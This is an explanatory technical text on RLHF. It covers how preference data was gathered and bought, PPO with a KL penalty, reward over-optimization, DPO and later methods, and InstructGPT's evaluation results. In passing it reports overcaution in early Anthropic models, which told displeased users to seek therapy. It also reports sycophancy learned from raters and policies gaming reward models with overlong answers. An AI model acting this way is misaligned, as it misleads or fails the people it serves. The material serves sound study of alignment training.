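Workers chatted with one of Anthropic's models and asked for help with any task that could be done in text. At each turn, the worker saw two responses and picked the more helpful and honest one, and the conversation continued from that response. A typical conversation yielded about four comparisons. The helpfulness data contained roughly 118,000 comparisons.

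Anthropic gave its workers more discretion than OpenAI did. It warned them not to reward invented facts or web addresses, but mostly let them decide what "helpful" meant. Bai and colleagues hoped that variety and the "wisdom of the crowd" would make up for lighter checking. They chose their regular workers by how well they wrote and how varied their conversations were, reasoning that people who write well also judge well. They did not select for agreement, and later found that researchers and workers agreed only about 63% of the time. Despite the warning, workers often preferred responses containing links that didn't work.

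That figure doesn't necessarily mean the data was poor. Bai and colleagues had workers review each other's conversations and found that agreement was a bad guide to quality. Choosing between responses got harder as conversations became more sophisticated, so workers who took on difficult topics often got lower agreement scores. On a sample of about 320 comparisons, the largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the workers did, even though it was trained on the workers' choices. It may have averaged out some of their individual mistakes. For reward models trained only on helpfulness data, responses with a given lead in score also won close to the share of comparisons that the Bradley–Terry model predicts.

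The conversational format caused a problem in Anthropic's other collection, for harmlessness. Workers tried to provoke harmful responses and picked the more harmful of the two, so each conversation became more harmful as it went on. After the first turn, the data contained few examples of thoughtful responses to harmful requests. Some early models recommended therapy or other professional help to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that workers collecting such data should mostly choose the better response.

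### Ratings, ties and who should judge

People compare responses more consistently than they rate them, and Lambert reports that developers usually train on rankings and keep ratings as extra information. Ratings seem to carry more information than rankings, which don't record that a pair rated 7 and 2 differs more than a pair rated 5 and 4. Developers can also turn ratings into comparisons. With UltraFeedback, a dataset with ratings from GPT-4, they commonly pair the highest-rated response to a prompt with a randomly chosen lower-rated one.

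Many projects ask raters which response is better and by how much. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic used an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint, so raters had to favor one response. They then discarded the comparisons with the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally, regardless of how strong each preference was.

OpenAI initially did almost the opposite by encouraging ties, but it dropped them before training. In both cases, the reward model was not trained on the closest comparisons. It had no examples labeled "equally good", so it could learn that two kinds of response were equal only when people disagreed about which was better. Its probabilities therefore describe which response people choose when they have a clear preference, which is narrower than what users in general would think.

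Lambert calls it an open question whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the responses, and traces the question to John Schulman, one of the researchers behind InstructGPT. The writer knows what the prompt meant, whereas a separate labeler has to guess. But a writer who has just expressed an opinion may reward a response for agreeing with it, which would teach the model sycophancy, or flattering users at the expense of accuracy. Anthropic's format depends on having the same person do both, because a live conversation can't continue until someone picks a response.

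Whether the person who asked or an outsider is the better judge of a response probably depends on the request. The person who asked can better judge whether a birthday message sounds like them, but may be worse than an outsider at judging whether their business plan is any good. But neither company's labelers fully had the advantage of the person who asked. Anthropic's workers knew what they had meant, but they were paid to think of requests and mostly had no use for the answers.

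### Judging the current model's responses

Lambert calls preference data on-policy when the responses come from the model being trained or a closely related one. Different models write differently, and a reward model is most reliable on text similar to its training data.

A reward model may misjudge kinds of text it wasn't trained on. Bai and colleagues tested theirs on two human-written responses to a question about how American presidential elections work. One said "I'm sorry but I don't know the answer" and suggested Google. The other was fluent but gave wrong numbers. The researchers considered the honest response better, but the reward model scored the fluent one much higher. They suggest this happened because the model had been trained only on model-written text. OpenAssistant had the reverse mismatch, with a reward model trained on human-written text and used to score model-written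 text, which may have contributed to its inconsistent results with reinforcement learning.

Anthropic also tested the value of fresh data. It retrained its models roughly weekly for about five weeks and gave workers the newest versions to talk to. Bai and colleagues then trained two models on the same number of comparisons, about 44,000. One used only comparisons between an early model's responses, and the other used equal parts from the early model, an improved version and the weekly models. Workers clearly preferred the model trained on the mixture. Because the amount of data and the training settings were the same, the advantage must have come from differences in the data's content, although the workers may also have become better at the job over those weeks.

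Comparisons get harder with each round of improvement to the language model, because two good responses differ less in quality. Anthropic's final reward model predicted workers' choices 74% of the time for responses from the early model, 70% for the improved version and 67% for the weekly models.

### Buying comparisons

Today, companies that want human comparisons usually buy them from firms such as Scale AI. Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000, which he considers small. After the buyer and vendor agree on detailed instructions, the data arrives in weekly batches over about six weeks. The early batches mostly help sort out misunderstandings, and the buyer expects to discard more of their data for poor quality than in later batches. By the fourth or fifth week, the data should be visibly improving the model.

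The timing is difficult because the responses have to come from the buyer's current model. Vendors schedule their workers weeks or months ahead, so a buyer can't wait until the model is ready. A team that falls behind may have to keep paying for judgements of responses from a model it no longer trusts. Human demonstrations are less urgent because they aren't tied to any particular model's output. Lambert thinks millions of dollars' worth of comparisons probably never contribute to a final model, and that few organisations have the expertise to use such data fully. Many new teams avoid the problem by using judgements from other models or a public reward model.

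The default terms of these contracts often forbid publishing the data. As of 2026, Lambert knows of no open model whose developers have released all its human preference data along with the methods for collecting it.

### HelpSteer3

The largest recent human collection he points to is NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which contains 40,476 comparisons covering general requests, science, code and 13 languages other than English. The prompts came from real ChatGPT conversations in two public collections, ShareGPT and WildChat. For each prompt, two different models from a pool of 17 wrote the responses. When a prompt was part of a longer conversation, these models also rewrote the assistant's earlier messages, so the user's follow-ups had been written in reply to different answers.

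More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions judged the responses, compared with OpenAI's roughly 40. Those who judged answers to science questions had relevant degrees, and those who judged code had worked as software engineers. The judges could search the internet but not use language models. Three to five people judged each pair on a scale from -3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero, and explained their choice in a sentence or two.

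Wang and colleagues then kept the three judgements that were closest together. If even these differed by more than two points, they discarded the pair as too subjective or too carelessly judged. Otherwise, they averaged the three and rounded the result. For example, from scores of -2, 1, 1, 2 and 3, they would keep 1, 1 and 2, whose average rounds to 1. The published data includes pairs with a final score of zero, but the researchers left them out when training reward models.

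The remaining judgements agree closely, with a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Agreement is high partly because of the filtering, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, so this figure isn't comparable with InstructGPT's 72.6%. Filtering removes mistakes, but it also removes requests on which careful people want different things, and those may be the most interesting ones for a study of what human judgements contain.

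The firm that organises the work may also affect how strongly workers prefer one response over another. Scale AI's workers, who handled the English and code tasks, mostly said that one response was clearly better. Workers for another firm, Translated, handled the other languages and more often chose "slightly better". Wang and colleagues suggest that the firms may have trained their workers differently, or that the prompts in other languages were easier.

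The researchers trained reward models on this data, starting from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, and tested how often they scored a correct response above an incorrect one. On the RM-Bench test, the model trained on all the data got 78.5% right. A model trained on 32,000 fewer comparisons, using only the 8,063 in other languages, got 82.4%, largely because it was less biased toward longer and more heavily formatted responses.

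However, the reward model that was more accurate on RM-Bench did not produce the better assistant. Wang and colleagues used two of their reward models to train Llama 3.3 70B further, and GPT-4 Turbo graded the results out of 10 on a test called MT Bench. The score rose from 8.29 to 8.81 with the reward model trained on other languages, and to 9.24 with the one trained on the English and code data, which had scored 79.9% on RM-Bench. Each run also used prompts from its own reward model's data, which may explain part of the gap. The English and code model had scored higher than the other on JudgeBench, another test of reward models. Lambert warns more generally about the mismatch between training a reward model to predict choices between existing responses and then using it to produce new ones.

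None of the 17 models that wrote HelpSteer3's responses was a Llama model, but Llama improved with both reward models. The improvement evidently did not require on-policy data, though such data may well have worked even better.

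## Training the model against the reward

OpenAI trained InstructGPT against the reward model for about 256,000 episodes. In each episode, InstructGPT received a customer's prompt and wrote one response, which the reward model scored. Over the run, it responded to each prompt roughly eight times.

### One step of PPO

OpenAI used PPO, an algorithm that Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, had tested on simulated robots and Atari games. For InstructGPT, one step went as follows:

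1. The training program drew 512 prompts, and the current policy wrote a response to each.
2. The reward model scored the responses.
3. The program subtracted a KL penalty, which grows as the policy moves away from the model it started as.
4. With the help of a second network, the value function, the program estimated how much better or worse than expected each token had made the result. This estimate is the token's advantage.
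5. The program split the responses into eight groups of 64. After each group it adjusted the policy, making tokens with a positive advantage more probable and tokens with a negative one less probable. A clipping rule limited the change.

The whole run took about 500 such steps and required four networks: the policy, a fixed copy of the starting model, the reward model and the value function.

### The KL penalty

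After the penalty, the reward for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is

$$R(x,y)=r_\theta(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $r_\theta$ is the reward model's score, $\pi_\phi$ is the policy being trained, and $\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}$ is the starting model, which OpenAI had fine-tuned on demonstrations. The logarithm is zero when both models give the response the same probability, and large when the policy is much more likely than the starting model to write it. The coefficient $\beta$, which OpenAI set to 0.02, determines how much this difference lowers the reward.

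Suppose the policy writes two responses to the same prompt:

| | Score | Log ratio | Penalty | Net reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 2.0 | 60 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Response B | 1.5 | 10 | 0.2 | 1.3 |

The reward model scores A higher, but training favours B. If both responses are 200 tokens long, A's log ratio is 0.3 per token, so the policy assigns each of A's tokens a probability about 35% higher, on average, than the starting model did. For B, the increase is 5%.

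The average log ratio over the policy's own responses is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. A single response can have a negative log ratio, which slightly raises its reward, but the average is never below zero.

The penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. It also helps stop the policy from giving the same high-scoring answer to every prompt. Ouyang and colleagues found that labelers gave low ratings to models trained with no penalty and to models trained with a penalty coefficient of 2. The best values were around 0.01 to 0.02.

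### Giving credit to single tokens

The reward model gives one score for a whole response, but the policy chooses one token at a time. The value function helps to divide the credit. It predicts, from the prompt and the response so far, how much net reward is still to come. With $V_t$ for its prediction just before token $t$ and $R_t$ for any reward that arrives with that token, the surprise at token $t$ is

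$$\delta_t=R_t+V_{t+1}-V_t$$

and the advantage adds up the surprises from that token onwards:

$$\hat A_t=\delta_t+\lambda\,\delta_{t+1}+\lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2}+\dots$$

The setting $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, controls how much credit a token gets for what happened later. The reward model's score is added at the last token, while each token has its own share of the KL penalty.

The question about the capital of Australia can serve as an example again, with made-up values and without the small penalties. The value function predicts a reward of 0.5 until the policy writes "Canberra", then predicts 1.2. The finished response receives a reward of 1.3.

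| Token | Expected before | Expected or earned after | Advantage if λ = 0 | Advantage if λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.8 |
| capital | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.8 |
| is | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Canberra | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| (end of answer) | 1.2 | 1.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

With $\lambda$ at 0, nearly all the credit goes to "Canberra", which is right here but depends on the value function being accurate. With $\lambda$ at 1, the opening words "The capital is" get as much credit as "Canberra". Other responses that begin the same way but continue with "Sydney" will earn low rewards, which cancels much of the credit given to the opening words. This cancellation takes more samples, so developers often choose a value between 0 and 1.

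Supervised fine-tuning couldn't tell "Sydney" from "the city of Canberra". Here the policy tries both, and their advantages differ.

### The clipped update

The advantages describe responses that the policy wrote before the update. If the program keeps adjusting the policy on the same batch, the estimates go out of date, and Schulman and colleagues report that the updates often became destructively large. PPO therefore tracks how far each token's probability has moved since the policy wrote the batch,

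$$\rho_t=\frac{\pi_\phi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

and maximises the average over tokens of

$$\min\big(\rho_t\hat A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)$$

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. OpenAI set $\epsilon$ at 0.2, so the range ran from 0.8 to 1.2. If "Canberra" had a probability of 0.25 and a positive advantage, raising the probability to 0.30 would improve the objective, but raising it further would not improve it any more. If an earlier update on the same batch had lowered the probability to 0.15, the minimum would select the unclipped term, so the gradient would still push the probability back up.

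Schulman and colleagues compared versions of the PPO training rule on seven simulated robotics tasks, using a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is the best result. Training without clipping or a KL penalty averaged -0.39, worse than a random policy, because one task went very badly. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82, and the best version with a KL penalty instead averaged 0.74.

InstructGPT used both clipping and a KL penalty. Clipping limits how much the policy changes on each batch, relative to the policy at the start of that batch. The KL penalty compares the policy with the starting model throughout the run, which limits the total change.

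### InstructGPT's full objective

PPO is a way of maximising an objective, and OpenAI's had one more term:

$$J(\phi)=\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\phi}\left[r_\theta(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\right]+\gamma\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathrm{pretraining}}\big[\log\pi_\phi(z)\big]$$

The first part is the average net reward over customers' prompts and the policy's own responses. The second is ordinary next-token prediction on texts $z$ from GPT-3's pretraining data, which rewards the policy for staying good at the task GPT-3 originally learned. The program used eight pretraining examples for every episode and multiplied their effect on the parameters by $\gamma=27.8$.

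Ouyang and colleagues call a model trained with $\gamma=0$ "PPO" and one trained with the pretraining term "PPO-ptx". They use "InstructGPT" to mean the PPO-ptx models unless they specify otherwise. Training the largest PPO-ptx model took about twelve times as much compute as fine-tuning on demonstrations.

### The alignment tax

OpenAI added the pretraining term because the first PPO models did worse than GPT-3 on several public language tests. Ouyang and colleagues call such a loss an alignment tax, and they worried that a high tax would give developers a reason to prefer capable models that follow instructions badly.

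These are the scores of the 175-billion-parameter models when the prompt included worked examples. Higher is better on all four tests.

| Test | GPT-3 | Demonstrations only | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (questions about a passage) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (questions that need counting or arithmetic) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
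| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

The pretraining term recovered most of the lost performance, and on HellaSwag the model outperformed GPT-3. Labelers liked the models trained with the term (PPO-ptx) and without it (PPO) about equally.

PPO-ptx worked less well when the prompt had no worked examples. On DROP, it scored 15.2 in that setting, while GPT-3 scored 27.5. The model trained only on demonstrations scored 15.8, so reinforcement learning probably wasn't the main cause of the lower score. Some of the gap may come from the scoring method rather than lost ability. The test compares the words of the response with a very short target such as "25 to 44", so a model that has learned to answer in full sentences loses points for the extra words.

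Ouyang and colleagues tried raising the KL penalty, a seemingly simpler repair that also holds the policy near an earlier model. In this test, on their 1.3-billion-parameter model, the penalty measured distance from GPT-3 itself. Even at a coefficient of 2, a hundred times the usual value, scores on DROP and SQuADv2 did not fully recover, and the reward fell sharply. A likely reason is that the penalty applies only to responses to customers' prompts, so it does not directly limit how the model handles an encyclopedia passage or a French sentence, whereas the pretraining data contains plenty of both.

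Lambert describes several later experiments in which reinforcement learning made models forget less than supervised fine-tuning did. One explanation is that a model changes less when it learns from its own responses than when it imitates someone else's text. In one of these studies, Shenfeld and colleagues found that the KL divergence measured on the new task very closely predicted how much the model forgot of older ones. These results suggest that a strong KL penalty should have protected InstructGPT and that PPO should have done less damage than training on the demonstrations, but PPO did more damage on three of the four tests above. The models, tasks and rewards in the later experiments differ too much from InstructGPT's to say why.

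### Over-optimization

The KL penalty also guards against over-optimization, in which the reward model's scores keep rising while the responses get worse. This can happen as training continues because the reward model predicts people's preferences imperfectly, and training favors whatever responses it scores highly.

Part of the explanation is selection. Suppose each score is a response's true quality plus a random error. The highest-scoring of many responses is probably good, but its error probably also raised its score. If quality and error follow bell curves of equal width, on average only half of its lead over the average score comes from higher quality. The scores therefore exaggerate the improvement, but quality still rises.

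Quality falls only if the policy finds responses that the reward model consistently overrates. For example, labelers might have compared answers of 50 to 300 words and usually chosen the longer one because it was more complete. A reward model trained on their choices may give even higher scores to 1,000-word answers, which few people would want, and the policy will then learn to write them. The labelers made no mistake in this example, but their judgements didn't cover the much longer answers that training produced.

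Measuring this with people would take a huge number of judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a model instead. They treated the scores of InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, the "gold" model, as the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they used 90,000 of these to train smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each smaller model and scored its responses with the gold model.

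The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the smaller model's score went on rising. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, this formula fitted the gold score under reinforcement learning:

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-b\log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $b$ depend on the reward model. With made-up values of 1 and 0.5, the gold score peaks at 1.36 when the KL divergence is about 7, and the improvement is gone by about 55. Larger reward models and more data both gave a higher peak, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly beat chance. Training on four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but making four passes over the same comparisons was no better than making one.

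Gao and colleagues also tested best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ responses and keeps the one the reward model scores highest, without changing the policy. The gold score followed a similar curve, $d(\alpha-bd)$. The researchers chose that formula from results for up to 1,000 responses, and it correctly predicted the results for 60,000. Over-optimization can therefore occur with any method that searches hard enough for high scores, not just PPO.

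Gao and colleagues found that at any given distance from the starting policy, the gold score was the same with the KL penalty as without it. The penalty only made the policy stop moving sooner, as ending the run early would have done. They warn that this result may depend on their settings. It is compatible with OpenAI's finding that labelers disliked models trained without a penalty, because in a run of fixed length those models would have moved further from the starting policy.

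They could not find a clean rule for how the amount of data affects the curve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence a developer allows, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\;K)}$$

Past a certain distance, the comparisons don't contain enough information to show which responses are better, and moving further only adds risk. The developer should therefore let $K$ grow with the logarithm of $M$.

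Aouad and colleagues tested the rule using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge, smaller reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest reward model, the square root of the logarithm explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain. A plain logarithm fit almost as well, at 99.0%, so the exact formula is uncertain, but a straight line explained only 57%. The rule also held when the researchers added noise that reversed a third of the labels. They selected or reweighted existing responses rather than training a policy, and the tests involved no human participants.

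Taken literally, the rule implies that increasing the number of comparisons from 30,000 to 300,000 raises the best achievable gain by about 11%. This makes it hard to justify buying human comparisons in bulk. Fresh comparisons, like the ones Anthropic collected weekly, could still help, since the theory assumes that the pairs are fixed in advance.

### DPO: the same objective without a reward model

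Running four networks at once is expensive, and PPO is difficult to keep stable. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to train on comparisons with a loss almost as simple as the one for demonstrations. DPO starts from the same penalised objective, without the pretraining term. For one prompt, the aim is to choose the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

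where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, usually the one fine-tuned on demonstrations. To find the best policy, define

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

with $Z(x)$ as the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of this policy:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

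Putting this back into the objective turns it into

$$\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the KL divergence. No choice of $\pi$ affects the first term. The second is at its best, zero, only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy. It takes the reference model's probabilities, multiplies each by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales them.

The formula also shows how weak InstructGPT's penalty was. With a coefficient of 0.02, one extra point of reward multiplies a response's probability by $e^{50}$, or about $5 \times 10^{21}$. OpenAI's 500 training steps almost certainly did not bring the policy near the optimum the formula describes, so the short run probably also limited how far the policy moved.

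Nobody can compute $Z(x)$, because it is a sum over every possible response. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and $Z(x)$ is the same in both, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that contains only the policy, the reference model and the comparison:

$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

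As before, $y_w$ is the response the labeler preferred and $y_l$ is the other one. The loss is the same as the reward model's, except that a response's score is now $\beta$ times the log ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model.

Suppose training has raised the preferred response's log ratio to +2 and lowered the other's to -3, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The scores are then 0.2 and -0.3, a difference of 0.5. The logistic function turns this difference into a 62% chance that the labeler prefers the preferred response, and the loss is $-\log 0.622\approx 0.474$. At the start of training, both ratios were zero and the loss was 0.693. The next update raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the other, with a strength proportional to the remaining 38%.

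The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two log ratios, so -1 for the preferred response and -6 for the rejected one give the same loss as any other pair with that gap. Because both log ratios are negative, the policy has become less likely to write either response, including the one the labeler chose. Lambert says this often happens with DPO, and that the lost probability then goes to responses outside the data. Some developers add a term that rewards a high probability for the preferred response.

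In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO controlled the sentiment of text better than PPO did, and matched or beat it on summaries and single-turn dialogue.

### Learning from responses the model no longer writes

In its usual form, DPO never samples from the policy during training. The survey *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes this as trading exploration for simplicity and stability. If a policy trained with PPO starts to end every answer with a string of compliments, the reward model scores those answers, and low scores will correct the habit. Under DPO, nothing scores the new habit unless it appears in the fixed preference pairs.

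DPO has an advantage when it matters what people actually chose, because each update comes from a recorded judgement. PPO learns from a reward model's predictions about responses nobody has judged. This lets each human judgement influence training on more responses, but it also trains the language model on any systematic error in the reward model.

Leaving out the reward model doesn't prevent over-optimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested DPO and related methods, with GPT-4 as the judge, and found that the formula from Gao and colleagues fitted the methods' win rates well. Correcting for length didn't solve the problem and may have made it worse.

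The pairs should also suit the model being trained. When they come from another model, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first fine-tuning the reference model on the preferred responses. The pairs for Tülu 3 included responses from the model being trained as well as from other models. But for Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, two open models from 2025, every preferred response came from a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and every rejected one from a Qwen model with 0.6 billion. According to Lambert, the idea is that the difference in quality within a pair matters more than which models wrote it. No person has to compare the responses in these pairs, because the larger model's response is always counted as better.

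Lambert reads the comparisons as showing that reinforcement learning works slightly better than DPO. He still recommends that most people start with DPO, because it lets them test changes to their data quickly and the data usually matters more than the algorithm.

### What recent recipes use

PPO has become less common. *WildTrace* (2026) lists supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning as the usual parts of post-training, with group relative policy optimization (GRPO) as its example of reinforcement learning. GRPO keeps PPO's clipped update but drops the value function. The policy writes several responses to the same prompt, and the group's average reward serves as the expected reward. If four responses score 1.5, 0.5, 0 and -1, the average is 0.25, and their advantages before rescaling are 1.25, 0.25, -0.25 and -1.25. Every token in a response gets the same advantage, so GRPO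 assigns credit less finely than PPO, but it has one less network to train.

Many developers now add on-policy distillation. The student model writes a response, and a stronger or more specialised teacher model assigns a probability to each token. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The student learns from its own responses, as in PPO, but gets feedback on every token instead of one score at the end. Lambert reports that the developers of Kimi K3 combined nine specialist teachers in this way, and that those of DeepSeek V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra used more than ten. He adds that laboratories are far from agreed on the method.

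*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) compares distillation with RLHF on ArenaHard v2, a test in which a model judges responses to open-ended requests. Distillation raised the score on hard prompts from 71.5 to 85.5 and the score on creative writing from 40.6 to 71.0 in 52 steps. RLHF took 160 steps to reach 80.7 on hard prompts and 71.2 on creative writing. Distillation was faster, but it can only pass on preferences that the teacher has already learned. The Nemotron developers still ran an RLHF stage after distillation to improve creative writing and other work that no program can check.

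## What the InstructGPT evaluations found, and whose preferences they measured

OpenAI's main evaluation of InstructGPT used 3,196 prompts from customers whose prompts were not in the training data. Labelers ranked several models' responses to each prompt. The models were GPT-3, GPT-3 fine-tuned on demonstrations only (the SFT model), and the versions trained with reinforcement learning, each in sizes of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. Ouyang and colleagues reported each model's win rate, which is how often labelers preferred its response to the 175-billion-parameter SFT model's. They chose this baseline because it performed near the middle of the group.

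The test prompts put GPT-3 at a disadvantage because they came from customers who were using an early InstructGPT and therefore wrote instructions. To compensate, the researchers also tested the models on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3. They added a version of GPT-3 with a few-shot prefix, which is text placed before each prompt to get GPT-3 to follow instructions. Two of the researchers competed to write the prefix, each spending an hour with GPT-3, and they used the prefix with the highest reward-model score.

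### How often labelers preferred InstructGPT

Labelers preferred the responses of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The table compares the largest InstructGPT with other models of the same size. The margins are 95% confidence intervals.

| InstructGPT compared with | How often labelers preferred InstructGPT |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85 ± 3% |
| GPT-3 with the few-shot prefix | 71 ± 4% |
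| SFT model | 73 ± 2% |

An 85% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 1.7 points on the Bradley–Terry scale, and a 71% win rate to about 0.9. About an hour of work on a prefix therefore closed roughly half the gap between GPT-3 and InstructGPT, which fits OpenAI's view that its training mostly "unlocked" abilities GPT-3 already had. The third row shows the gain from reinforcement learning over imitation, though the SFT model had also seen far fewer customer prompts.

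The results hardly changed on the prompts written for GPT-3, although the larger InstructGPT models did slightly worse there. Labelers also recorded that InstructGPT attempted the right task and kept to explicit limits, such as "two paragraphs or less", more often than GPT-3, and that its language was better suited to a customer assistant. Sexual, violent and abusive content was too rare in either model's responses to show a difference.

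### Invented facts, toxicity and bias

In a closed-domain task, such as summarising an article, the response should use only information from the prompt. GPT-3 added invented information in 41% of these tasks and InstructGPT in 21%. For example, when a labeler asked for a shopping list based on a recipe for stuffed zucchini, InstructGPT listed eight zucchini and a pound of beef, though the recipe gave neither amount.

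OpenAI also used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions, many of which invite a common misconception. Models trained to grade the answers rated 69% of the largest InstructGPT's answers as both true and informative, compared with 25% of GPT-3's. Human graders found a smaller improvement, and the smallest InstructGPT did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size. Two of the test's creators, Stephanie Lin and Owain Evans, had pointed out that the automatic grades overstated the gains. Ouyang and colleagues wrote in the preprint that InstructGPT was truthful and informative "about twice as often" as GPT-3, but wrote only "more often" in the version published at the NeurIPS conference.

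For toxicity, the models completed 5,000 sentence openings, many of them rude or violent, and an automatic classifier scored the results. The researchers ran the test with no instruction, with an instruction to be polite, respectful and unbiased, and with one to be as biased and offensive as possible. These are the average scores for the 175-billion-parameter models, where higher means more toxic:

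| Instruction | GPT-3 | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.231 | 0.234 |
| Be respectful | 0.233 | 0.196 |
| Be offensive | 0.285 | 0.400 |

When instructed to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that instruction, the advantage disappeared, and when instructed to produce offensive text, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3. The training seems to have made the model better at following instructions about toxicity rather than less toxic in general.

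InstructGPT showed no improvement over GPT-3 on bias, which the researchers measured with pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as whether a mechanic tells a customer that "he" or "she" had finished the repair. An unbiased model would find both sentences equally likely, which gives the pair an entropy of 1 bit. A split of 79% to 21% gives about 0.74 bits, and both models averaged 0.74 on sentences of the mechanic type. When the models were told to be respectful, InstructGPT's average fell to 0.70 and GPT-3's rose to 0.80. Ouyang and colleagues noticed that instructions made their models more certain of their choices, whether or not the choice matched a stereotype, and this measure counts greater certainty as more bias.

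### FLAN and T0

Training on public task collections such as FLAN and T0 works well for tests that resemble those collections. *The Flan Collection* (2023), which describes a larger successor to FLAN, reports gains of 3% to 17% over earlier open collections on tasks left out of training.

Fine-tuning GPT-3 on FLAN or T0 worked much less well for OpenAI's customers. Labelers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78 ± 4% of the time and to the T0 model 79 ± 4% of the time. The FLAN and T0 models were about as good as GPT-3 with the few-shot prefix. The FLAN model's reward score stopped rising after about 400,000 examples, so more data of the same kind would probably not have helped.

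Ouyang and colleagues blame the public prompts for the FLAN and T0 models' worse results, but InstructGPT also had reinforcement learning, which those models lacked. The SFT model also lacked it, so it is a fairer comparison. Labelers preferred the FLAN model to the SFT model only 30% of the time, and the T0 model 27% of the time. The researchers call both models "slightly" worse than the SFT model, which understates the difference.

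That result is the first evidence that the source of the prompts matters, but the answers differed too. Labelers from the same team that judged the test wrote the demonstrations, whereas the answers in the public datasets were often only a label or a short phrase. A model trained to answer in one word will lose when a customer wants a story, whatever prompts it trained on. The result is also weak evidence about real customers' prompts in particular, because labelers had written most of the prompts for the SFT model. To isolate the effect of the prompts, OpenAI could have had its labelers write new answers to a sample of FLAN's prompts.

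The FLAN results also show that win rates against a shared baseline are a better guide to which model labelers prefer than to how often they prefer it. From the two models' win rates against the SFT model, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that labelers would prefer InstructGPT to the FLAN model 87% of the time. When labelers compared the two directly, they preferred InstructGPT 78% of the time.

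### What the training cost

A petaflop/s-day is the amount of computation a machine does in one day at a thousand trillion operations per second. Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days. Fine-tuning the largest model on demonstrations took 4.9, and training the largest InstructGPT with reinforcement learning and the pretraining term took 60.

Training on human demonstrations and preferences improved the responses more than making the model a hundred times larger did. Ouyang and colleagues therefore concluded that further work on alignment was a better investment than larger models, at least for their customers' tasks. They also say that collecting the data and running the experiments cost only a fraction of what GPT-3 did, but they don't say how much they paid the labelers.

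The balance has since changed for models trained to reason. In experiments with models of 50 million to 680 million parameters, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that, for a given amount of compute, the best results came from using about 20% to 28% of it for reinforcement learning, with larger shares for larger models.

### Mistakes that remained

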